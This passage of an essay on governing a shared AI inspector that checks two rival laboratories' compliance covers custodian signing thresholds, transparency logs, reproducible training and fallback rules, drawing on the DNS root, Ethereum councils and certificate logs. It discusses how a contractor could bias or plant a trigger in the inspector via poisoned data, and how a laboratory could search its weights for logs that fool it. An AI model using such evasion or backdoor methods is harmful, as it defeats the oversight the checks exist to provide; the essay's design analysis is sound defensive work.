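| Monitor how well ICANN or PTI does the work | The Department | A committee of PTI's customers, with periodic reviews |

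The operators' own documents confirm the present division of work. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) states that PTI validates requests from top-level domain operators and the maintainer carries them out. Verisign (2024) describes its part as signing and distributing the zone.

A new body, the Empowered Community, can reject ICANN's budget and strategic plans, veto changes to its fundamental bylaws and remove directors. Its five members represent address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. To dismiss the whole Board, four of the five must agree and no more than one may object. But the Empowered Community doesn't vote on individual changes to the root zone, so no one inherited the Department's right to stop a change before it took effect.

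### Objections from opposite sides

Senator Ted Cruz and other American opponents of the transfer argued that it would give authoritarian governments more influence over the internet. Four states sued to stop it, but a judge turned them down on the last day of the contract. Supporters replied that governments have only one of the five seats, and that continued American control would have strengthened the case for moving the whole system to the United Nations. No government has taken control of the root in the ten years since, though that is a short time to judge by.

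Others complain that the United States gave up too little. ICANN, Verisign and both key sites are still on American territory. In 2016 an American appeals court refused to let victims of terrorism seize the country domains of Iran, Syria and North Korea to collect on judgments against those states. The court reasoned that a seizure would harm the domains' users and the DNS as a whole, but the fate of the three governments' domains had depended on judges they had no part in choosing. Defenders answer that the community's powers are enforceable only because some country's courts will uphold them. That is a good reason for ICANN to be based in some country, but it doesn't settle which one.

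A more technical objection is that the ceremony is partly for show. The operator controls the secure rooms, the modules and the safes, and it can drill a safe open. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* states that a committee of the operator reviews its rules every year. The operator also invites the outsiders who act as officers, and IANA says it involves them to build confidence and acceptance among internet users. Secret misuse would still need many people to cooperate, because the operator divides access among different employees, and drilling a safe would leave evidence on camera and on the safe. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of a rogue employee or a thief, but a weaker one to the risk of a decision by ICANN's management or an American court order that also required silence.

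### What custody of the inspector's key would control

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. ICANN refused, saying that its role is to keep the internet working and that it doesn't act unilaterally to disconnect domains. Dmitry Burkov, one of the crypto officers in El Segundo at the time, was Russian, but his post gave him no say in the decision. If ICANN had agreed, PTI would have processed the change, and Verisign would have edited the file and signed it with its own key. The officers would not have been asked to approve anything, because the root key signs only keys.

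Officers could protest by staying away from the next ceremony. Each site has seven officers and needs three to use the key, so five would have to stay away to block it. PTI could then use the other site, so a complete boycott would take ten of the 14 officers. Even then, the policy requires emergency procedures for a shortage of officers. If those failed too, the existing signatures would expire and lookups would fail on every resolver that checks them, which makes a boycott hard to use against a single bad decision.

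Suppose A and B split their inspector's signing key among seven custodians and require three of them to sign each new version. The contractor delivers a retrained model that scores compliant files in B's log format half a point too high. Its representative reads out the hash, the custodians confirm that it matches the file, and three of them sign. Although the custodians have done their job properly, B will still receive more than four times as many false alarms as A. They have ruled out a thief, a forged file or a version that the contractor signed in secret, but they haven't controlled the training, the choice of examples, the alarm level or the wording of the rules.

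Copying the root's two kinds of key would weaken the custodians further. The contractor would sign weekly updates with its own key, which the custodians would renew each quarter. This would avoid slow approval of weekly changes, but the custodians would never see individual versions. If the contractor were dishonest, they could only refuse to renew its key, by which time it could have been issuing harmful updates for up to three months.

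The laboratories could ask the custodians to judge each version before signing it. The custodians would then need expert staff, access to test results, and a way to reject one version while the previous one stays in use. They would also become worth bribing or pressuring, and A and B would argue about every appointment. Custodians who only compare hashes need little expertise, so A and B can choose them mainly for honesty and independence.

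It would be simpler to keep the two jobs apart. Experts from A and B would examine each version, and each laboratory would sign the hash of the file it accepts. The custodians would sign a file only if it had both approvals, whatever the contractor told them. They would enforce the laboratories' decision without judging the file themselves, so the quality of the inspector would still depend on how well the experts had examined it.

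## How many approvers to require and whether to rotate them

If an update needs M signatures from N custodians, M captured custodians can pass a bad update. It takes N − M + 1 to block a good one, because that leaves only M − 1 others to sign. These two numbers add up to N + 1, so with a fixed number of custodians, each extra required signature means that it takes one more person to pass a bad update and one fewer to block a good one. Making both harder requires more custodians. The internet's root key uses a threshold of three of seven, which is sensible because its signatures must not lapse. A and B have more to fear from a bad signature than from a late one, so they may want a higher threshold.

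### Seven custodians and a shared weakness

Suppose that an attacker captures each of seven custodians with probability 0.1, independently, and that a captured custodian signs bad updates and refuses good ones. The chance that the attacker has at least k of them is

P(k) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7 − i), for i from k to 7.

If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a common cause leads to the capture of all seven approvers at once, the chance rises from P(k) to 0.02 + 0.98 × P(k). The common cause could be a shared supplier of signing devices, a shared employer or a shared government.

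| Signatures needed | Bad update can pass | Good update can be blocked | Can pass, with common cause | Can be blocked, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 2.6% | 0.02% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.00001% | 52% | 2.0% | 53% |

If captures are independent, a bad update can pass a five-of-seven rule about once in 5,700 cases. With the common cause it can pass once in 50, over 100 times as often. Under a three-of-seven rule the risk is 4.5 per cent, and the common cause matters less because independent captures account for more than half of that. No threshold brings the risk below 2 per cent. Raising the threshold from five signatures to seven lowers the risk by about 0.02 percentage points, while halving the probability of the common cause lowers it by a whole point. A and B would therefore gain more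 from finding out what their custodians have in common than from arguing over how many signatures to require.

The 10 and 2 per cent are assumptions. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, also starts by assuming 10 per cent and independence, but warns that approvers can collude, or that someone can coerce or hack them all in the same way. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain whose users have had to set many such thresholds.

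### Requiring both camps to approve

When rivals appoint the custodians, a common cause is close to certain within each camp. Suppose A names three, B names three, and they choose the seventh together. A's three will probably vote as A wishes. If A can also capture each of the other four with probability 0.1, its chance of passing an update that harms B depends on the rule:

- With any four of seven, A needs one more signature and gets it 34 per cent of the time.
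- With any five of seven, A needs two more and gets them 5 per cent of the time.
- If the update needs two of A's three and two of B's three, A must capture two people whom B chose, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time.
- If it needs all three of B's, the figure is 0.1 per cent.

Under either of the last two rules, which make custodians vote by bloc, the seventh custodian is no longer worth bribing, and B can concentrate on vetting its own three. But these rules also give each laboratory a veto, which brings the delays and bargaining that consensus brought to the Open Skies Treaty. Voting by bloc also doesn't protect against sources of failure that both blocs share, such as the contractor who prepares the file or the maker of the signing devices.

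### Short captures and long ones

Custodians who serve for years give an attacker time to work on them. A and B could instead draw seven names for each term from a pool of 30 people. Suppose six of the 30 are captured already. The chance that a draw includes at least five of them, enough to pass a bad update under five of seven, is

[C(6, 5) × C(24, 2) + C(6, 6) × C(24, 1)] / C(30, 7) = 1,680 / 2,035,800,

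or about 0.08 per cent. Over 100 draws, the chance that it happens at least once is about 8 per cent. Boards with three or more captured members, enough to block a good update, turn up in 12 per cent of draws, so A and B should expect about a dozen of them.

A board drawn once and kept for all 100 terms has only a 0.08 per cent chance of being captured, but if it is captured, it stays captured throughout. The average number of captured terms is the same with rotation, which replaces a small chance of a long capture with a much larger chance of a short one. Rotation is worthwhile if the harm ends with the term, but not if a captured board can do lasting harm in a single term, for example by approving a model with a hidden trigger or handing the signing key to its allies.

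The result changes if custodians are captured while in office. Suppose everyone in the pool is honest, and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance each year of capturing each serving custodian. If the same seven serve for ten years, the attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of controlling at least five by the end. If seven new people take over every two years, the chance of this happening at any point in the decade is under 0.1 per cent. Rotation therefore helps against patient attackers like Jia Tan, who spent two years gaining control of XZ, provided that they have not captured people in the pool.

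### Upgrade councils on Ethereum

Many Ethereum users save money by using rollups, separate networks that process transactions and post compressed results to Ethereum. Programs on Ethereum hold the users' money, and whoever can change those programs can take it. Many rollups give this power to a security council whose members each hold a key.

Arbitrum, a leading rollup, has a council of 12 that needs nine signatures, according to Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. (The DAO is the body of people who hold Arbitrum's token and vote with it.) Optimism's council needed ten of 13 in 2024, as L2BEAT's *Stages update* describes. By contrast, any three of five people could immediately rewrite the rollup of dYdX, according to *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024). The ENS DAO, which runs a naming service on Ethereum, has a council that needs only four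 of eight signatures but may do nothing except cancel malicious proposals. The last two columns below apply the same 10 per cent assumption, without a common cause:

| Body | Signatures needed | Power can be misused | Power can be blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum | 9 of 12 | 0.00002% | 2.6% |
| Optimism (2024) | 10 of 13 | 0.000002% | 3.4% |
| dYdX (2024) | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| ENS | 4 of 8 | 0.5% | 0.04% |

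For the two large councils, independent capture is so unlikely that almost all the remaining risk must come from common causes. L2BEAT, an organisation that rates rollups, tries to limit these through its criteria. *The Stages Framework* requires at least eight members and a 75 per cent threshold for Stage 1, the middle rating. Members should come from different companies and jurisdictions, the rollup must publish their names or pseudonyms, and L2BEAT counts several keys held by one organisation as one.

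Enough members to block a decision must also come from outside the company that runs the rollup. Base's *Security Council* cites this rule for Base, the rollup launched by the exchange Coinbase. The rule is the closest to voting by bloc, but it is weaker. In a council of eight that needs six signatures, the company may have five members and so need only one of the three outsiders. If it has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each outsider, it has a 27 per cent chance of capturing at least one.

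Few rollups meet even these criteria. In mid-2025, only eight of 136 reviewed projects had reached Stage 1, according to Bankless' *keeping l2s honest*. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined L2BEAT's July 2025 data on 129 projects. In 111 of them (86 per cent), the people in charge could change the programs instantly, so users had no time to withdraw their money first. The researchers also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025, of which 19 were outages or similar disruptions and few involved upgrades. They still treat instant upgrades as a high priority because a malicious one could cost users everything. A short list of incidents over three years is weak evidence of how often such a rare event occurs. L2BEAT cautions that its ratings measure decentralisation, not security.

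Arbitrum also rotates its council. Token holders elect six of the 12 members every 12 months, so each member serves about two years. Someone who won all six seats in an election could block any action but could not pass one alone. The constitution recommends that no more than three members belong to one organisation, because four could block an action. Elections also have weaknesses. In 2025 the security company Trail of Bits reviewed new election code and found a flaw that could have made the replacement of members fail (*Offchain Labs Security Council Update*, 2025).

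The supply of qualified people is also limited. In October 2025, Arbitrum's council included a member from L2BEAT, which rates Arbitrum, and members from the security companies Certora and OpenZeppelin. A and B would face a worse shortage, because few people can judge a retrained language model, and even fewer of them have never worked for either laboratory or its suppliers.

### Delay periods and the fast path around them

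An upgrade that Arbitrum's token holders vote on takes at least 42 days from the first poll to the change, including waiting periods that let users who object withdraw their money. With nine signatures, the council can skip the vote but not the waiting periods. In what the constitution calls a "true security emergency", nine signatures are enough to make a change immediately. The council used this power at least four times between October 2025 and October 2026.

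The fastest emergency action took about two hours. On 13 October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation warned Security Council members of a software fault at 12:23 p.m., and 11 of the 12 were able to join a call. They received the finished change at 1:48 and it took effect at 2:30, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). Members checked the change themselves without an outside audit, which was reasonable because it altered only one setting.

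The most contested use followed the theft of tokens worth over $290 million from Kelp DAO, another Ethereum project, on 18 April 2026. Kelp relied on a single verifier to confirm transfers, a one-of-one rule, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*. Two days later, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that the thief had moved to Arbitrum. The council changed a program on Ethereum so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name, moved the money, and changed the program back. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes these steps and adds that Arbitrum's contributors prepared the transaction and the council verified it.

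Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) reports that nine of the council's 12 members approved the freeze, and quotes a member on "countless hours of debates". Law enforcement had advised on who the thief was. Most of those who replied to the notice on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, since a vote would have come far too late. Several of them still objected that nobody had published criteria for using the power this way, and one pointed out that the council could freeze any account. The constitution's only test is whether there is a true emergency, and the council itself decides what counts as one.

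Releasing the money took much longer than moving it in. Delegates backed the release the following month, but the remaining steps needed another 35 days, according to Bankless' *arbitrum dao approves 70m eth release despite court imposed restraining order*. Investigators suspected North Korean hackers of the theft, and Charlie Gerstein, a lawyer for people with an American court judgment against North Korea, had served a restraining notice on the DAO with a New York federal court's authorisation. One court was therefore trying to bind everyone who had a say in the decision, and no approval threshold protects against a common cause like that.

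In May 2026 the council fixed a flaw in the delay mechanism that would have let an outsider stop approved upgrades from taking effect. An attack would have spent seven days in a queue, and the council could have undone it, as Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) acknowledges. The threat was therefore less urgent than "emergency" suggests, though the ordinary process would have taken longer than seven days. Members signed 40 minutes after the change was ready, again without an outside audit. On 1 October they paused new programs of a type that attackers were learning to exploit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Arbitrum’s ARB Extends Weekly Slide After Security Council Takes Emergency Action*.

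None of these four actions looks like an abuse, but they show how much members depend on whoever prepares the file, because on two occasions members had about 40 minutes with the finished version. Acting quickly can also reduce openness. During a 2024 emergency, Arbitrum released repaired software without its source code to avoid revealing the fault to attackers, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report*.

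An easier approval path for routine updates can also undo a strict rule. Arbitrum's council once let seven of its 12 members approve routine upgrades, subject to a delay. A group that needed nine of 12 signatures to act was supposed to stop bad upgrades during that delay. But both groups had the same 12 members, so once seven had agreed, only five were left to object. The real threshold was therefore seven, according to a proposal that Goverland reproduces. Under the 10 per cent assumption, the capture of seven members is about 300 times likelier than the capture of nine. Token holders then voted to raise the routine threshold to nine, as Tally records.

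The threshold for stopping an update should be low, because the more signatures a rescue needs, the fewer members an attacker has to keep from signing. L2BEAT worked through such a case for Optimism, where a false result would have taken effect after seven days unless ten of the 13 council members reversed it. An attacker could have succeeded by bribing four members to do nothing, or only one if the rule had required all 13 signatures. Buterin suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks, which gives the others time to act without letting that member change anything.

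A and B could lose the benefit of voting by bloc the way Arbitrum lost its nine-of-12 rule. If ordinary updates need both blocs but any four custodians can act in an emergency, A again needs only one more signature. An emergency path should therefore drop the waiting period but still require approval from both blocs. It could even require all six of the laboratories' custodians to approve. If each independently refused 10 per cent of the time, at least one would refuse 47 per cent of the time, but a blocked emergency update could still take the ordinary path.

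A narrower emergency power would be safer but less useful. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a pause, used by some rollups, that ends automatically. Nobody can use such a pause to install anything, but it also cannot close a loophole that B is using, and stopping the inspections would benefit B.

Delay also helps A and B less than it helps the users of a rollup, who can withdraw their money before a change they dislike takes effect. The waiting period for A and B only needs to be long enough for their experts to examine the new version. An emergency version could skip the wait but expire after 30 days unless it passed the full examination by then, which would limit a bad version to a month of verdicts.

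## Making every update visible and checkable

However many approvals A and B require, approvers need to know which file they are approving, how the contractor made it and whose verdicts it will change. Software engineers can prove that everyone has the same file, and often that a program came from its published source code. Tracing a trained model back to its training data is much harder, and researchers have only recently managed it for small models.

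### A list that nobody can secretly rewrite

Suppose A and B each host a copy of the inspector so that neither has to send its logs away. The contractor could then send B a stricter version than A. Both versions could carry valid signatures, because a key can sign any number of files. To prevent this, A and B can require the contractor to enter the hash of every version in a transparency log, a public record that people can add to but not secretly alter. Each laboratory's machine then refuses any version missing from the log.

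The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. With four versions, it works like this, where H means "the hash of":

a = H(version 1), b = H(version 2), c = H(version 3), d = H(version 4)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

The operator signs the root, which changes if anyone alters any of the four versions. To check that version 3 is in the log, B's machine computes c from its own file. The operator sends d and p, which the machine uses to compute q and then the root. The result must match the signed root. In a log of a million entries, the operator needs to send only 20 hashes for this check.

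B can also check that the operator has not changed earlier versions. When the log held three versions, B kept a copy of its root, H(p, c). After version 4 arrives, the operator sends p, c and d. B uses these to compute the old root, H(p, c), and the new one, H(p, H(c, d)), and both must match the roots the operator signed. If the operator had replaced version 2, p would be different and the computed old root would not match B's copy. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies both checks for logs of web certificates.

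### What the certificate logs have caught

Engineers devised Certificate Transparency after the DigiNotar break-in of 2011. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, and many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed for it. Firefox began doing this on desktop in February 2025, according to Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025), and later on Android, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026).

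Chrome had required logging for one class of certificates since January 2015. That September, Thawte issued a google.com certificate of this class, and Google learned of it from the logs, as Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) explain in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*. Symantec, Thawte's owner, then disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google needed only a few minutes to find several more questionable certificates in the same logs, and passed them to other browser makers to check for themselves.

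A log doesn't stop anyone from issuing a bad certificate, and somebody has to read it to find one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the web company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All of them were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates such logs itself and sells monitoring to others, but it didn't notice the certificates until outsiders raised the matter in September 2025.

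Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) admits to three failures. The company's alert system didn't cover certificates issued for IP addresses, it produced too many alerts to review by hand, and Cloudflare had therefore not turned it on for all its domains. Staff also misjudged two outside reports before acting on a third. Fina, which issued the certificates, told Cloudflare they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Cloudflare still called the detection lucky, because most programs that use its service don't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs.

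A and B should find it easier to read their log, because weekly updates would add about 50 entries a year. Each laboratory also has a strong motive to look at every entry.

The operator of a log may also cheat. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses an attack in which the operator signs a promise to include a certificate but never includes it. People who only read the log will miss the omission because they don't know about the promise. An operator can also show different lists to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

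### Witnesses who sign before anyone accepts

Independent witnesses reduce the need to trust the operator. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that computers refuse a statement, such as a software update, until a varied group of witnesses has checked, recorded and signed it. In the version that transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes, a witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking that the new list extends the old one.

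One honest witness is enough to show that a list only grows, but ensuring that everyone sees the same list takes more of them. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and each machine requires ten signatures. To get two conflicting lists accepted, the operator would need ten signatures on each, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both, which no honest witness would do. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) argues that witnesses can use this approach to prevent an operator from showing different lists, whereas earlier methods could only detect it later.

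The network that transparency.dev describes has 15 devices with custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, runs it. No threshold protects against a common cause of failure like this, and transparency.dev wants more independent operators.

A and B don't need outside witnesses to make sure they see the same list. If each machine accepts a root only when both laboratories have signed it, the contractor can't show B a different list unless B itself signs two lists. Outside witnesses would matter more in a dispute, when a third country wants to know which version of the inspector produced the accusation against B.

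Like custodians who only compare hashes, witnesses don't judge what is in the log, so they will sign a log that includes a harmful version if the contractor enters it openly.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit, on different machines. *Lila* (2026) describes the aim as a link between source and program that outsiders can check. An independent rebuild would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, and could have exposed the code that Jia Tan put only into XZ's release files.

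Reproducible builds help only if someone rebuilds the software to check it. The web browser Chromium and the mobile system GrapheneOS are reproducible, but according to *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025), very few independent verifiers exist, and users benefit only if app stores and installers act on the results. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), a study of an Android app store, also warns that software that people could once rebuild exactly may later fail the check. Such a failure can be a sign of an attack or just of a change in build tools.

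A successful rebuild does not check the source code itself, so *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) also recommends routine source audits. It recommends a way of building the compiler (the program that translates source code) from scratch too, because a corrupted compiler would insert the same malicious code into everyone's rebuild.

A and B can follow all of this advice for the inspector's host software, with each laboratory acting as an independent verifier.

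### Why a training run doesn't repeat

Publishing a model's weights lets A and B confirm that they have the same model, but it doesn't show how the contractor arrived at those weights. The developers of some models, such as OLMo and Pythia, also publish the training data and recipe. Anyone with enough computers can then repeat the run, but they will end up with slightly different weights.

Repeating the same training run can give different results because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100, the result rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that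 even the same chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently, and that the differences can build up over a training run. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which repeating the same run on different platforms produced a 2.9 per cent difference in accuracy.

A and B could accept a repeat run that comes close to the original, but they would have to decide how much difference to allow. Any tolerance might leave room for a trigger, since about 250 planted documents were enough to insert one in Souly and colleagues' experiments. *SciCheck* (2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which two honest runs start from different random weights and end in different but equally valid models. It therefore judges partly whether a run looks genuine, so it will sometimes reject honest runs and accept dishonest ones. A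 and B can fix the starting weights with the seed they make together, so over a short stretch of training the results differ by little except rounding.

### Proving a run, and what it costs

Programmers can force every machine to add in the same order. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library of operations that does this. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at Gensyn, the company that developed RepOps, used it in *OPEN-1B* to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They also fixed the order of the training data and the random numbers, and published the data, the code and the model's state after every 100 steps. Anyone can now repeat any step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple laptop and compare the result bit by bit. No single machine could feasibly repeat the whole run, so the team wants many auditors to check a few steps each.

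Training took 29.5 days on six machines with eight graphics chips each, about five times as long as it would have taken with ordinary optimised software. To keep the cost down, the team used about a tenth of the text used to train a comparable OLMo model, and the resulting model scores lower. Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as proprietary, so unless auditors can read its source code, they have to trust Gensyn for that part.

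*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids most of this work by checking only a sample of the training steps. At every step, the trainer's computer records a fingerprint of the weights in a chain of signed entries. The system then replays randomly chosen steps to check that each leads from one fingerprint to the next. If it replays 1 per cent of the steps and the trainer cheated in 250 steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent. The chance falls to 1 per cent if the trainer cheated in only one step.

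| Approach | How it checks training | Reported cost | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition (Donaghy and colleagues) | Auditors repeat steps and compare every bit | About 5 times the training time | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Fingerprints with random replay (Liu and Sharma) | The system repeats a sample of steps | Up to 1.19 times the training time | 2 billion parameters |
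| Zero-knowledge proofs | A cryptographic proof covers every step and reveals nothing else | Just under a second per step | 10 million parameters |

Liu and Sharma consider zero-knowledge proofs usually too slow to be practical. If proof time grows in proportion to model size, one step for a model with 8 billion parameters would take up to 13 minutes. Their own faster method runs a disguised program on the trainer's computer and assumes that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. They call this an engineering assumption, and it would be risky against a state with a good intelligence service.

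Exact repetition is probably the better choice for A and B because most of their updates would be short fine-tuning runs. If a run normally takes ten hours, the reproducible version would take about two days, and A and B could each repeat the whole run instead of a sample. It is unknown whether the slowdown would stay at five times for a model large enough to be a good inspector.

### Running the old and new inspectors side by side

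Even a perfectly documented update may treat one laboratory worse, so A and B also need to compare what the two versions do. Suppose that the retrained model again scores compliant files in B's log format half a point too high. The shared machine runs the old and the new version on last year's files, 50,000 from each laboratory, all of them compliant. It releases only these counts:

| | A's files | B's files |
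|---|---|---|
| Alarms from the old version | 68 | 68 |
| Alarms that disappear | 20 | 20 |
| New alarms | 20 | 262 |
| Alarms from the new version | 68 | 310 |

Retraining shifts some borderline scores by chance, which accounts for the 20s but not the 262. If chance changes were equally likely to affect either laboratory, a split as uneven as 20 to 262 would almost never happen.

Rounding can also change a verdict when a file's score is very close to the alarm level. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies six potential obstacles to making a model give exactly the same output twice. A and B should therefore first run the old version twice on the same files, to learn how many verdicts change without an update.

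The counts show that the update affects B far more than A, but A may reply that the new version is better at catching B, and B can't refute this without opening its files. The contractor should therefore have to explain the changed verdicts in a way that the shared machine can test. Suppose the contractor says that the model misreads restarts in B's new format and counts one run as two. An agreed program can rewrite the 262 files in A's format inside the machine, and the new version can read them again. If 250 of the alarms disappear, the format caused them, and A learns this without seeing any of the files. If the alarms remain, B's position is much weaker.

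Explaining each of the 322 changed verdicts individually would take one person about four weeks, at half an hour each. It makes more sense to group them by cause, test each cause once, and examine individually only the changes that no cause explains. The 20 alarms that disappeared from B's files need to be checked the same way, since B won't question them.

### Test cases that the other side can't see

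Each laboratory can also test new versions on its own premises with its own cases, since both hold the complete model. A might write 100 forged logs in which a supposed nine-hour crash hides a training run. If the old version catches 90 of them and the new one only 60, A has a good reason to refuse its signature, even if the joint counts look fine. A has to write such logs itself because B will not contribute a log format that it knows will fool the inspector. B would care more about honest files that the new version wrongly flags.

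Keeping the cases secret stops the contractor from training the model to pass them. But it also makes the results hard to use in an argument, because B may suspect A of inventing cases that any sound version would fail. A can partly answer this suspicion by publishing the hash of its case file before the contractor delivers the new version. A then can't choose cases to suit the version's mistakes, and the shared machine can run the file and release the score. To prove that a case is fair, however, A has to show it to someone. The contractor may then train on it, so A needs a new one.

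Liu and Sharma's method can show that a trainer used a certain example or, if the verifier has access to the training data, that the trainer did not use it. A could use the method to check that none of its cases had leaked into the contractor's data. Because the check compares hashes, it would presumably miss a reworded copy of a case.

### Why the contractor did it, and for whom

Suppose the contractor leaves out 3,000 of B's sample logs, saying they were of poor quality. The published data shows the omission. Repeating the run gives the same weights, and the comparison reveals the extra alarms against B. These checks don't establish whether the contractor made an honest judgement, was careless or wanted to please A. The correction is the same in each case, but whether to keep the contractor depends on the reason.

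A public change can also go unrecognised. Donaghy and colleagues state that an audit can show which biases may be present in a model but doesn't remove them. Anyone could read the constants in Dual EC, but the constants didn't reveal whether someone held a backdoor. If 250 of a million published training logs contain an unusual header, A's experts have to notice the header and guess what it is for. Side-by-side runs won't help them if B leaves the header out of its real logs until the new version is in use.

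### What publication gives away

Public logging of web certificates has already helped attackers. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) found that the logs exposed website names that owners might have wanted to keep private, and that people were using these names to scan the internet for targets, some probably with malicious intent.

An inspector's records would reveal more. B can already search the weights for logs that fool the model. The training data would also show B which kinds of log the model was not trained on, and the contractor's explanations would show which loopholes the next version closes. If the old and new versions ran side by side for three months, B would have three months to find new loopholes.

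A and B can hide most of this from the public by logging only hashes. That protects their secrets but doesn't prevent evasion, because the laboratories that need to check the inspector are the ones that might try to evade it. They could agree to keep the newest training examples with the contractor and reveal them to each other when the next version replaces the current one. Each version would then be fully checkable only after it was replaced, and until then A and B would have to rely on their own tests and on the contractor.

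## What happens when the parties do not agree on an update

If B refuses to sign an update, new logs still keep arriving and something has to judge them. The agreement between A and B therefore needs a fallback rule for what happens to the inspector when they can't agree on a change. The rule also affects negotiations that succeed, because each laboratory compares the proposed version with what it would get by refusing.

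### Four fallback rules

The simplest rule is to keep using the old version. A machine that accepts only files signed by both parties does this automatically. Inspection continues during the dispute, and neither party can impose a change on the other. But a laboratory that has found a loophole in the inspector can block any update that would close it.

Under a second rule, inspection stops until the laboratories agree on an update. This puts pressure on both to settle, but not equally. A laboratory that wants to exceed the compute limit loses little when inspection stops, while one that keeps to the limit and fears that its rival won't has much to lose. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, describe a similar deadline. After Theresa May's government gave formal notice that Britain would leave the European Union, Parliament had two years to approve a deal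 or face a chaotic exit. Members of her own party who wanted a harder break feared that exit less than she did and obstructed the deal, and she had to step down.

The agreement could instead let a disputed update take effect provisionally. This repairs faults within days, but it puts the drafter's version into use while the other side has to argue for its removal. A and B could reduce this advantage by running both the old and new versions, attaching consequences only to verdicts that both versions reach, and letting the new version expire after 30 days, like an emergency version.

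Finally, people could take over until the laboratories agree. Human inspectors don't depend on the contractor's software, and their methods can last for decades, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's have. But they remember what they read, and reading 100,000 files a year at half an hour each would take about 30 people working full time, so they would have to examine a sample. A laboratory can also turn them away, as Iran turned away IAEA inspectors when it suspended cooperation with the agency.

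### The power to make the only offer

The party that drafts the update can gain from the fallback rule even if everyone else has a veto. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this using school budgets. In many American districts, officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the district gets a fallback amount fixed by law. An official who wants to spend as much as possible will ask for the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

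Suppose that the possible versions of the inspector lie on a line. B's favourite is at 0, and the contractor, who leans towards A, wants the version at 1. The further a version is from 0, the less B likes it. If the fallback is at distance f from 0, B accepts any version x for which

|x| ≤ f,

so the contractor proposes x = f, or x = 1 if f is greater than 1. With a fallback at 0.2, the contractor gets 0.2. With a fallback as bad for B as a version at 0.8, it gets 0.8. B has the same veto in both cases and signs willingly each time.

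Romer and Rosenthal were still preparing to test the model in Oregon when they published. They explain that a school district there could raise a certain amount without asking voters. In simplified terms, the limit was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6 per cent each year, so a base of $1,000 in 1916 would have allowed about $37,000 by 1978. Many districts had a very low base, and some had none, so voters who rejected the budget risked leaving their schools with almost no money. The model predicts that these districts would spend more than similar ones with a high base.

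The model assumes a single vote and a drafter who knows exactly what the voters will accept. But the contractor would have to guess how much B dislikes the fallback, and might ask for too much and get nothing. The drafter's power also depends on nobody else being able to propose an alternative. If B could propose its own version, the contractor could no longer limit the choice to one update or none.

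### An inspector that gets worse with age

The fallback doesn't stay at 0.2 if the old version stops working well. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay* (Callander and Martin, 2016) extends the model to laws that fit the world less well each year. Everyone would benefit from a repair, but the drafter can bundle it with a change in its own favour.

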